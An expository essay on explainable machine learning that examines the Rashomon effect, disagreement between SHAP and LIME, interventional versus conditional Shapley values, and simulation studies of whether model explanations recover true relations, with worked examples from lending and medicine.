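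Finite data make some multiplicity unavoidable, as the title of Paes, Cruz and colleagues (2023), *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect*, suggests. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, give a bound that shows how large the problem can be. They assume independent cases, a finite number of models $C$ and an error between 0 and 1. To be sure with probability $1-\delta$ of including every model whose true error is below some threshold, an analyst with $n$ cases should raise the threshold by

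$$\varepsilon_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This version has no complexity penalty. With a million models and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold rises by 2.9 percentage points for 10,000 cases and by 0.29 points for a million cases. The bound covers the worst case, but a paired comparison of two similar models can detect much smaller differences.

### What more data can settle

More data reduce sampling error but don't narrow the Rashomon range at a fixed tolerance. In the example, a 95% confidence interval for $b_1$ extends about $2/\sqrt{n(1-\rho^2)}$ on either side of the estimate. This is the Rashomon formula with $e = 4/n$, so the Rashomon range at a tolerance of 0.02 is about as wide as the confidence interval from 200 cases. With 20,000 cases and a correlation of 0.99, the confidence interval shrinks to ±0.1, but the Rashomon range at that tolerance is still ±1.0.

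Parikh writes that multiplicity from finite samples vanishes as the data grow, if the class contains the true process. This is right only if the analyst also reduces the tolerance. Donnelly and colleagues prove that the set measured on a sample approaches the set for the whole population, which in the example is an ellipse, not a single point. A fixed tolerance suits an analyst who only needs predictions and can accept an extra error of 0.02. An analyst who wants to know whether $x_1$ or $x_2$ matters should reduce the tolerance as the data allow, because the small difference in error is the evidence for which one matters.

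Tightening the tolerance doesn't help if $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, because every model with $b_1 + b_2 = 1$ then has the same error. The analyst needs data in which the two inputs differ, perhaps from an experiment that changes one of them.

Unmeasured causes are harder to detect because they can give all the good models the same wrong explanation. Suppose nobody recorded $x_1$. The best model is then $0.99x_2$, with an error of 1.02. At a tolerance of 0.02, the coefficient of $x_2$ ranges only from 0.85 to 1.13, so every good model gives $x_2$ a strong positive effect. More data would confirm that $x_2$ predicts the outcome, but changing $x_2$ while $x_1$ stays the same would not affect the outcome.

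*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes the information lost by drawing a finite sample from the information lost earlier, in reducing the world to a set of variables and chance. Better data and algorithms can reduce the loss from sampling, but the paper treats the earlier loss as irreducible. Parikh is more specific about the remedy, which is to collect different data, such as new measurements or experiments, or to add assumptions that the existing data can't test.

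The direction of causation can remain unknown even when the data include all the relevant variables. Suppose $X$ and $Z$ are correlated but become independent once $Y$ is known. Parikh points out that $X$ could affect $Y$, which affects $Z$, or $Y$ could affect both $X$ and $Z$. Changing $X$ would change $Z$ in the first case but not in the second, and no amount of observational data can distinguish the two cases.

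Donnelly and colleagues try to allow for unmeasured variables by enlarging the Rashomon set. Fixing a missing variable at each of its possible values would give a separate model of the outcome for each value. The analyst chooses an error threshold high enough to include all these models and reports the range of importance across the larger set. In their simulations, partly based on real data, the ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

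The method is less useful when the missing variable is as important as $x_1$. If $x_1$ is fixed at 2, the corresponding model predicts 2 for everyone and has an error of 6, while predicting the average for everyone has an error of 2. The threshold would have to allow models that are less accurate than one with no inputs. The analyst also has to choose the threshold without seeing the missing variable, so a narrow range is only as trustworthy as the belief that the data already include most of the important variables.

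## Is the fault in the model, the explanation method or the question?

In the calculations so far, the fault has been in the model. If a model predicts the outcome from $x_2$ when the real cause is $x_1$, even a perfect description of the model is wrong about the data. But an explanation method can also misdescribe a model that has learned the right relation. And when the model and its explanation are both right, a reader can still mistake the explanation for the answer to a different question.

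All of this can happen to the lender with the two loan models. If the lender explains the postcode model, it will find that postcode matters, because the model has learned a relation that differs from the true one. For the income model, the conditional version of SHAP attributes 4.8 of the ten percentage points to postcode, although the model doesn't use postcode. If the lender wanted a description of the model, the fault here is in the explanation method.

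Suppose that insecure work causes both low incomes and defaults, and that the lender doesn't record job security. The income model still predicts as well as the recorded inputs allow, and the practical version of SHAP correctly attributes ten points to income. But neither the model nor SHAP estimates what happens when someone's pay changes, so the lender would be wrong to conclude that a pay rise would cut a borrower's risk from 25% to 5%.

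In a simulation, we can look for the source of a wrong explanation by replacing the fitted model with the true formula. If the explanation becomes right, the model was at fault, and if it stays wrong, the cause is the method or the question. Nobody has the true formula for real data, but anyone with access to a model can run it on as many cases as they like, so it is easier to test whether an explanation matches the model than whether the model matches the true formula.

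### Several explanations of one model

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one of them had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They usually counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top features, ranked features differently or gave the same feature opposite signs.

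The team then compared six methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP. One test used a neural network that predicts a risk rating for criminal defendants from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on credit data with 20 inputs. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

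In a follow-up survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. A more recent benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (2026), found that no method was best in every setting and warns against choosing one by reputation.

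Each comparison involved a single model, so the Rashomon effect can't explain the disagreement. The methods measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't imply that most of the explanations were wrong. For example, two methods can both be right about the model $3x_1 + x_2$ but rank its inputs differently. Suppose both inputs average zero, and the case being explained has $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 2$. A method that reports slopes gives 3 and 1, so it ranks $x_1$ first. SHAP multiplies each slope by the input's distance from its average, which gives 0.3 and 2, so it ranks $x_2$ first.

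The results fit this account. Two of the six methods report slopes, and they agreed strongly with each other. Two others multiply slopes by the input's value or its distance from a baseline, and they also agreed with each other. The two pairs consistently disagreed strongly. In a linear model with a baseline of zero, the two methods in each pair would give identical numbers.

Two explanations can both be right even when they give a feature opposite signs. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, by Rawal and colleagues, shows four explanations of one network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. SHAP gives the patient's body mass index (BMI) a negative score, meaning it counts against diabetes, while LIME gives it a positive one. Both could be right if the predicted risk rises with BMI and this patient's BMI is below average. A doctor who saw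 only one explanation could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

### Close copies that miss what matters

Researchers call a simple copy of a complex model, such as the one LIME fits, a surrogate, and they often judge it by how closely it tracks the original. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested whether a surrogate that tracks a neural network closely also captures what makes the network accurate. If $f$ is the network and $g$ the best linear surrogate, the fidelity score is

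$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

This is an R², but it measures how well the surrogate predicts the network's outputs instead of the real outcomes. On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.92. Against the actual costs, the scores were:

| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear regression trained on the costs | 0.78 |
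| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

Anyone who wanted a simple account of insurance costs would have done better to ignore the network and fit an ordinary regression.

The surrogate misses only 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, but that 8% seems to include most of the network's advantage over the ordinary regression. If the network's errors were unrelated to the inputs, losing that 8% would lower the R² from 0.87 to about 0.80, close to the ordinary regression's. Something else must explain the further fall to 0.67. If the network had learned the true average cost for every set of inputs, its best linear approximation would be the same as that of the costs themselves. So either the network made systematic errors that the surrogate copied, or some detail of the fitting made the surrogate worse.

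Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict California house prices, using only homes from the middle 80% of the income distribution. The surrogate tracked the network about equally well on those homes and on the top 10%, with a fidelity score near 0.65 for both. Its RMSE for predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 lower in the top group, because the network no longer fitted the data well there. The nearly unchanged fidelity score did not reflect this poorer fit.

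### Do the models differ, or only their explanations?

When two equally accurate models receive different explanations, researchers can check whether the models also behave differently. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) did this in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* for California house prices (20,640 cases, eight inputs) and red wine ratings (1,599 cases, 11 inputs).

For each dataset they trained 85 models from six families, including linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for housing, all boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. It left 27 for wine, 16 of them forests and 11 boosted trees. They compared the explanations for each pair of models on 50 test cases.

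If SHAP ranks different features first for two models and the difference is real, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other model's. A test of this is to change each feature by a fixed amount and record how far each model's prediction moves.

| | Housing | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which SHAP's top feature differed | 10% | 12% |
| Share of those differences not matched by the models' sensitivities | 76% | 66% |
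| Comparisons in which LIME's top feature differed | 3% | under 1% |

If the sensitivities were unrelated to SHAP's choice, each model would pass about half the time and both would pass about a quarter of the time, so the failure rate would be about 75%, close to what the tests found. Multiplying the first two rows shows that the models differed in their top feature and behaved accordingly in only about 2% of comparisons for housing and 4% for wine. Spieker and colleagues suggest that differences between explanations within a Rashomon set are often artifacts of the explanation method.

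This is good evidence that a difference between two SHAP explanations needn't reflect a difference in how the models respond to changes, but weaker evidence that SHAP is wrong. For the model $3x_1 + x_2$ above, the correct SHAP values would fail this test, because they put $x_2$ first although the model is more sensitive to $x_1$. According to the paper, too, a failed test doesn't necessarily mean the explainer has failed.

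The selected models were also closely related. No linear model or neural network was accurate enough to enter either set, so the comparison lacks most of the contrasts in the Rashomon quartet. LIME's near-perfect agreement is hard to interpret, because one feature may dominate in all the models or LIME's simple local fits may hide the differences between them.

### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

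Tests like these assume we know what a faithful explanation should get right. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established criteria can each rank a different explanation of the same prediction first.

Their example is a model with four inputs, each present or absent. With all four present, the score is 20. Removing one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. The first criterion measures how well an explanation's numbers predict these four drops, using mean squared error. The second measures how much the score falls when only the explanation's top two inputs are kept, and the third measures how much it falls when those two are removed.

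| Attributions to inputs 1 to 4 | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Score lost if only the top two remain (lower is better) | Score lost if the top two go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The criteria disagree because the inputs interact. Removing input 3 alone lowers the score by 2 points and removing input 4 alone lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Either input can largely replace the other, so a test that removes one at a time makes both look unimportant.

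Shanklin and colleagues argue that none of the criteria is correct in general. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of attributions could be a claim about what happens when one input changes or about which inputs are enough to produce the prediction. The choice between them depends on what people will use the explanation for.

They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Past missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values, the averages over orderings that SHAP computes, split the 4 points equally, so the short history and the high use get 2 each. A notice with two reasons would then list the missed payments and the inquiries,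 although correcting either the short history or the high use would lower the score by the full 4 points. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking the factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would then attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

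### True to the model or true to the data

The two versions of SHAP are also suited to different questions. Researchers call the practical version interventional because it sets an input to a chosen value without changing the inputs correlated with it. This changes the model's inputs, not the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the interventional version is true to the model and the conditional version is true to the data.

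Suppose the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ both predict 1 when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The interventional values are (1, 0) for $f$ and (0, 1) for $g$, because each model responds to only one input.

For the conditional values of $f$, assume that the inputs are normally distributed. With nothing known, the expected prediction is 0. Knowing $x_1$ raises it to 1, and learning $x_2$ afterwards adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.99, so $x_2$ receives 0.99 and $x_1$ only the remaining 0.01. The averages over the two orders are

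$$\phi_1 = \frac{1 + 0.01}{2} = 0.505, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{0 + 0.99}{2} = 0.495$$

For $g$ the two numbers change places. The difference model from the previous section, $2x_1 - x_2$, also predicts 1 in this case:

| Model | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | (0.495, 0.505) |
| $2x_1 - x_2$ | (2, −1) | (0.515, 0.485) |

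The conditional values are almost the same for all three models, but they attribute part of $f$'s output to a variable that $f$ doesn't use. They also don't have better data fidelity in every sense. If the true process is $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$, then $x_2$ adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. The interventional explanation is exactly right about this for $f$ and entirely wrong for $g$, while the conditional explanations are about half wrong for both. If the question is only which inputs are associated with the outcome, the conditional values are a good answer, since each input alone predicts $y$ almost equally well.

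Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts whether people will die within five years from their age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The model doesn't use BMI, so BMI has an interventional value of zero. The conditional version gives BMI credit because it is correlated with the other inputs, which would mislead a developer debugging the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar case where only the interventional version shows whether a model depends on BMI or on weight. But credit for an unused variable can also be useful. If a lender leaves race out of a model, the conditional version can show that other inputs are acting as proxies for it.

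Researchers disagree about which version is better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing financial risk because the interventional one evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes serious problems with both versions, including that the conditional one requires a further model of how the inputs are related, which can itself be wrong.

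Chen and colleagues tested their view that the choice depends on the use. In the first test, they trained a model to predict default on loans from an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by their attributions, then set the features to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost certain, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average. The test also measured only the predicted risk, so it doesn't show that the applicants would have become less likely to default.

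In the second test, which concerned discovery, the team took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. If the lasso keeps the wrong gene, conditional values still give some credit to the right one, just as they give credit to $x_1$ when explaining $g$. They also give credit to genes with no effect, but a laboratory that will test the top candidates anyway may accept some false leads to avoid missing a cause.

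Changing the model had a similar effect. With interventional explanations for both models, an elastic net, whose penalty tends to spread weight across correlated genes, also recovered more of the causal genes than the lasso. Fitting it took seconds, while one part of the conditional calculation took six hours. Changing the model can therefore improve a poor result, even when the explanation method described the original model correctly.

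### Attributions and the effects of changes

Neither version of SHAP tells a reader what would happen if someone changed an input in the real world. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, define this effect for a standardized input $X_i$ as

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_i = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_i = -1)]$$

Here "do" means that someone sets the input to that value, instead of merely observing it. They compared these effects with SHAP's importance scores in five small simulated systems:

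| Role of the input | SHAP importance | Does changing it affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | High | Yes |
| Shares a recorded cause with the outcome | Low | No |
| First link in a causal chain | Low | Yes |
| Last link in a causal chain | High | Yes |
| Consequence of the outcome | High | No |
| Joint consequence of the outcome and another input | High | No |

The chain shows that the fault can lie entirely with the question. Suppose $x_2 = 0.8x_1$ plus noise, and $y = x_2$ plus noise. The best model's prediction of $y$ is $x_2$, so the interventional version of SHAP correctly gives $x_1$ zero credit. Yet raising $x_1$ by one unit raises $y$ by 0.8 on average, and raising $x_2$ by one unit raises it by 1. The conditional version doesn't report these effects either. If both inputs have variance 1, it gives (0.4, 0.6) for a case with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The effects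 overlap because $x_1$ affects $y$ through $x_2$, so no method that divides a prediction of 1 between the inputs can report both.

Inputs that are consequences of the outcome cause the opposite mistake. A lender's records might include the number of collection letters sent to each borrower. This number predicts default very well, and a correct explanation of an accurate model will rank it highly, but sending fewer letters won't prevent defaults.

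Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated datasets with known effects to estimate the effects in a new table of data. On new simulated datasets with linear relations, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for estimates based on simple correlations. When there were hidden common causes, the correlations with the true effects were 0.74 and 0.60. The method still depends on causal assumptions, which come from the choice of simulations. When several causal structures fit the data equally well, it returns an average of their effects, weighted by how common each structure was in training.

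### What should an explanation describe?

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far an explanation of a model should inform us about the world. *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) argues that an explanation should often reveal real patterns, and that a pattern is more credible when different good models agree on it. Among the models of reoffending studied in *Variable Importance Clouds*, those that rely more on race rely less on criminal history. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of one of these models therefore doesn't show that race is objectively unimportant.

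The argument for agreement comes from the philosophy of science. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is less than 1%. But models in a Rashomon set learn from the same data, so they are hardly independent, and Hancox-Li leaves open how far they can be treated as independent. They can all share a mistake. If nobody recorded $x_1$, every good linear model in the earlier example gives $x_2$ a strong positive effect, and their agreement makes the wrong conclusion look more secure.

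Hancox-Li accepts that real patterns don't always matter. Someone who only wants to check a model's arithmetic needs an accurate description of that model. But developers who want to improve a model can use real patterns to decide which data to collect and which features to build. Real patterns also matter to people who ask why a lender refused them credit, since they are likely to take the explanation as a justification and may not know that many equally good models would have led to different explanations. An organization can also deliberately manipulate its customers by choosing, from those explanations, the one they will find most acceptable.

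Rawal and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They hold that explanations should show how equally accurate models differ, because a regulator or developer needs to know which models use a protected characteristic such as race. Pushing every explanation towards one ideal answer would hide those differences. Under this principle, which they call model relativism, the interventional values (1, 0) and (0, 1) are more useful than two nearly identical pairs.

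They also require that explanations depend only on how a model behaves on realistic cases, which makes models hard to tell apart when their inputs are correlated. Their test takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds cases that are similar on those features alone, and checks how well those cases predict the model's output. Suppose $f$ labels a case positive when $x_1$ is above zero, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.99. An explanation that ranks $x_1$ highest would score close to 100%, and one that wrongly ranks $x_2$ highest would still score about 95%. If the two inputs always matched, the scores would be equal.

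The two positions conflict only if one explanation has to serve both purposes. A hospital checking a model before using it needs to know what that model does, as Rawal and colleagues say. A researcher who wants to learn about the disease needs what Hancox-Li describes, and should look at many models or collect better data.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explanations that aren't exactly true even of the model. Fleisher argues that a simple explanation can help people understand a complex model without reproducing it perfectly, just as scientists learn from scientific models that simplify and distort what they describe. This is a response to the objection that methods such as LIME offer mere rationalizations, because they compute something different from the original model and sometimes predict differently.

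Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks which distortions are acceptable. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that emissions from roads spread only five kilometres, while those from farms travelled much further. This assumption changed the result by shifting blame from roads to farms, and the modellers later removed it.

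One test Sullivan proposes is to remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the decision stays the same. Spieker and colleagues ran a related test by changing features with attributions near zero. On average, 26–33% of these features altered the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed amount. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate has a similar problem, because the small part of the network it leaves out seems to account for much of the network's accuracy.

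Sullivan also distinguishes how well an explanation represents a model from how well the model represents the world. An explanation that ignores the links between inputs can still be a good idealization of a model that ignores them too. But it is unlikely to help a rejected applicant who asks what to change before applying again, because taking a better-paid job in another city, for example, would change their income, postcode and length of employment together.

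## How often do accurate models misstate known relations?

To measure data fidelity directly, researchers need to know the true relations, so they simulate the data. They generate outcomes from a formula, train models on the simulated data alone, and compare explanations of the models with the formula. In these tests, explanations of accurate models usually get the main relations right, but some are badly wrong. The results also depend heavily on what the researchers count as the truth.

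### Direction and strength in 81 datasets

In the 2026 version of their study, Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying four factors, including how strongly one input was correlated with another. For each dataset, they chose the most accurate model they had trained, as a careful analyst would, and explained it with SHAP and LIME. They then scored each explanation for direction and strength.

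Suppose the true formula is $y = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ plus noise, where the inputs are independent and the inputs and the noise all have variance 1. Two fitted models get different parts of it wrong:

| | Formula | Directions right | Inputs from strongest to weakest | Strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ | | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | |
| Model A | $3x_1 - x_2 + 1.5x_3$ | 3 of 3 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0.5 |
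| Model B | $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.1x_3$ | 2 of 3 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1 |

To check direction, we raise one input by a unit and hold the others fixed, which changes that input's SHAP attribution by its coefficient in the model. For $x_3$ in model B, the attribution falls slightly while the true outcome rises, so model B has the wrong direction for that input. Model A swaps $x_2$ and $x_3$ when inputs are ranked by strength, which lowers its ranking's correlation with the true ranking to 0.5. Both models have an R² of 0.85, so their accuracy doesn't reveal either error.

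Average alignment across the 81 datasets was high, but the distributions had long tails of low scores. The lowest were about 0.5, which for direction is roughly what guessing would give. Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the datasets fell below 0.8, 0.7 or any other threshold, so their results show that the best available model can be badly misaligned, but not how often this happens.

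They also compared ten models per dataset whose accuracies were within 3 percentage points. In one extreme case, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it 11th of 20. The average spread in rank was about 10%, or roughly two places in a list of 20. Three points is also a wide margin. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about one point, so an analyst could probably have ruled out some of the ten models.

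The true ranking in the strength test comes from applying the explainer to the true formula. Using the same explainer on both the formula and the model isolates the model's errors, but it can't reveal faults in the explainer. If the explainer gives credit to an irrelevant input in both cases, the two rankings agree and the score is perfect. The scores are also averages over the top five features, so false credit for a minor input may lower them only slightly.

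Only one feature in each dataset is correlated with another, and at the highest correlation setting it is an exact copy. No model can then learn from the data which of the two belongs in the formula, so some of the misalignment was unavoidable. Real datasets often contain groups of related measurements, which could make the problem more or less severe than in the simulations.

### Why an earlier test gave much worse scores

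The first version of the study, from 2024, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Wang and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 3 to 100 independent inputs, a yes-or-no outcome set by a linear rule, and no noise. The models' test accuracies ranged from 82% to 99%, but with more than 20 inputs, SHAP generally gave the right sign less than half the time, and LIME did little better.

SHAP's score was based on whether the sign of each attribution matched the sign of the input's effect. But for a linear model, SHAP multiplies the coefficient by the input's distance from its average, so a positive coefficient gives a negative attribution for every case below the average. With symmetrically distributed inputs, even the true formula would score about 0.5. The low score is therefore mostly a result of treating the sign of a single SHAP value as the sign of an effect, and is weak evidence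 about whether the models had learned the right relations.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work for this property of SHAP. They proposed correcting for it by dividing each attribution by the input's distance from its average, which leaves the coefficient. On simulated credit data with ten inputs, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. The direction test in the 2026 version avoids the problem by measuring how the attribution changes when the input changes, so the average cancels out.

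LIME reports slopes, so its low score needs a different explanation. Wang and colleagues prove that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model exactly, given suitable settings and enough generated variations. The low score could therefore come from the settings or from the fitted models. The smallest datasets had 100 rows, with 80 used for training, which is very little for learning dozens of coefficients.

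A similar caution applies to *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), which tests SHAP on a synthetic dataset with four relevant features. The rank correlation with the true importances, averaged over cases, was 0.71 for SHAP and 0.97 for the paper's own method, which uses a language model to generate explanations. With four features, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.8, so SHAP's average was slightly worse than one swap per case. But SHAP's ranking depends on how far each case is from the average, so if the true importances are the same for every case, SHAP would score below 1 even on a perfect model.

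Correlation between inputs also reduced alignment in the credit data. In the original simulation, the credit score depended on four other inputs, and being married affected whether an applicant had a cosigner. SHAP and LIME almost never gave marriage the right sign. When Wang and colleagues made the credit score and the cosigner independent of the other inputs, alignment improved for both methods. LIME's average rank correlation rose by about 0.2, and it became good at identifying the one, two or three most important features, which it had rarely or never done before.

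Some of that improvement may come from a change in what counts as the true effect. The true effects equal the coefficients in the formula when the inputs are independent, but not in the original data, apparently because the effect of marriage there includes its effect through the cosigner. An explanation that holds the cosigner fixed would leave that part out, even if the model were perfect.

### Is accuracy necessary?

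Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" for an explanation to match the data. Their results clearly support "insufficient", since the most accurate model for a dataset could still score about 0.5. In the 2024 version, even a neural network with an AUC of 0.99 had imperfect alignment on the credit data. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.)

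The evidence that accuracy is necessary for alignment is that the two rise together. In the 2026 version, each extra 0.05 of accuracy went with a gain of 0.104 in SHAP's direction alignment. That is a large effect, but it can't continue indefinitely because direction alignment can't exceed 1. The 2024 version compared neural networks with AUCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99 on the credit data, and alignment improved with each increase in AUC. The weakest and strongest networks had the same starting weights but were trained for different lengths of time.

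In these experiments, a less accurate model is one that has learned less. The 2026 simulations vary accuracy by changing the amount of training data and the models' settings, while the noise stays fixed at 0.1. But a model can also have low accuracy because the outcome is hard to predict, even if the model has learned everything there is to learn. In a demonstration in Wang and colleagues' online appendix, for example, noise caps the model's accuracy at 72%.

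Noise affects predictions and explanations differently. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{prediction error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the model's average error over many possible training sets, and variance is how much the model changes from one training set to another. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) similarly splits the error of a partial dependence plot, measured against the plot for the true function, into squared bias and variance, with no separate term for noise. Noisy outcomes make the plot more variable, but more training data can reduce that variability, whereas it can't remove the noise from prediction error.

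For example, suppose $y = 0.2x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ and the noise each have variance 1. The best possible model has an R² of $0.04/1.04$, or about 0.04. It correctly predicts whether $y$ is above its average only 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. With 100,000 cases, however, a regression estimates the coefficient with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100{,}000}$, or about 0.003, so an analyst would learn the effect of $x$ to within about 3%.

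Similarly, the income model in the loan example predicts every borrower's true risk, yet its squared error is only 8% lower than if it predicted the average risk for everyone. It classifies borrowers no more accurately than a model that predicts everyone will repay, because no borrower's risk exceeds 50%.

So a low score is a reason to doubt the explanation only if a better score was possible. Analysts can sometimes estimate the best possible score. If many cases have identical inputs, the variation in their outcomes shows how much noise there is. With many continuous inputs, hardly any two cases match, so the best an analyst can do is try several flexible models and see whether any scores much better.

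### Truth that doesn't depend on the explainer

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, calculated the true importance of each variable directly from the simulated process, without applying an explanation method to it. They did this for four definitions of importance:

- Structural importance records whether the true function depends on the variable at all.
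- Marginal importance is how much the variable improves the best prediction when it is the only input.
- Conditional importance is how much it improves the best prediction when all the other inputs are already available.
- Shapley importance averages the improvement over all orders in which the inputs could be added.

One of their examples shows how far apart these can be. The outcome is the product of two independent inputs, $Z$ and $W$, plus noise. A third input, $Q$, is correlated with $Z$ but isn't in the formula. If each input has mean 0 and variance 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the values are:

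| Input | In the formula? | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | Yes | 0 | 0.19 | 0.230 |
| $W$ | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.635 |
| $Q$ | No | 0 | 0 | 0.135 |

No input is useful alone, because the average outcome is zero whatever value that input takes. $Z$ and $W$ have identical roles in the formula, but $W$ has five times the conditional importance because $Q$ can largely replace $Z$. $Q$ has some Shapley importance because it helps when $W$ is known and $Z$ isn't. An analyst who called this a mistake would be using a different definition of importance.

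The main experiment covers 48 scenarios with 50 simulated training sets each. The training sets have 200 or 1,000 cases and 10 or 50 inputs, some in pairs with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. Outcomes follow one of four kinds of formula: linear, threshold, a mixture of curves, or products of inputs. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared three kinds of boosted trees, an elastic net and two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. The foundation models are pretrained networks that take the labelled cases as context and predict outcomes for new cases without further training.

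To estimate conditional importance, they refitted each model without one variable and measured how much its error on new cases increased. Unlike SHAP, this method uses the actual outcomes of the new cases, so it is meant to describe the data rather than one fitted model. They then selected the variables with the highest estimates and checked how many had a real conditional effect.

The models mostly selected the correct variables. For linear and threshold formulas, every model averaged at least 94% correct selections. For products of inputs, all but the elastic net averaged between 79% and 83%. Selection was easier than it would be in practice, because the procedure was given the number of variables to pick, and random picks would have been right about 35% of the time.

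The scores behind these averages vary much as Wang and colleagues' results do. For TabPFN-3 on products of inputs, the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points between scenarios. In one of the hardest scenarios, with 50 inputs, 1,000 cases and a correlation of 0.9, TabPFN-3 selected about 67% of the variables correctly and TabICLv2 about 57%. The boosted trees averaged 75%, although they predict less accurately than the two foundation models on products of inputs in general.

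The elastic net provides another test of whether accuracy is necessary. It is a linear model, so it can't represent a threshold or a product. The noise limits R² to 0.80 in every scenario, and subtracting each model's reported excess error gives these averages:

| Model | R², threshold | Correct selections, threshold | R², products | Correct selections, products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.74 | 95.9% | 0.58 | 81.9% |
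| TabICLv2 | 0.74 | 97.1% | 0.54 | 81.5% |
| XGBoost | 0.67 | 94.3% | 0.25 | 78.9% |
| LightGBM | 0.67 | 95.5% | 0.28 | 80.5% |
| CatBoost | 0.70 | 95.5% | 0.40 | 82.9% |
| Elastic net | 0.56 | 97.3% | −0.01 | 36.5% |

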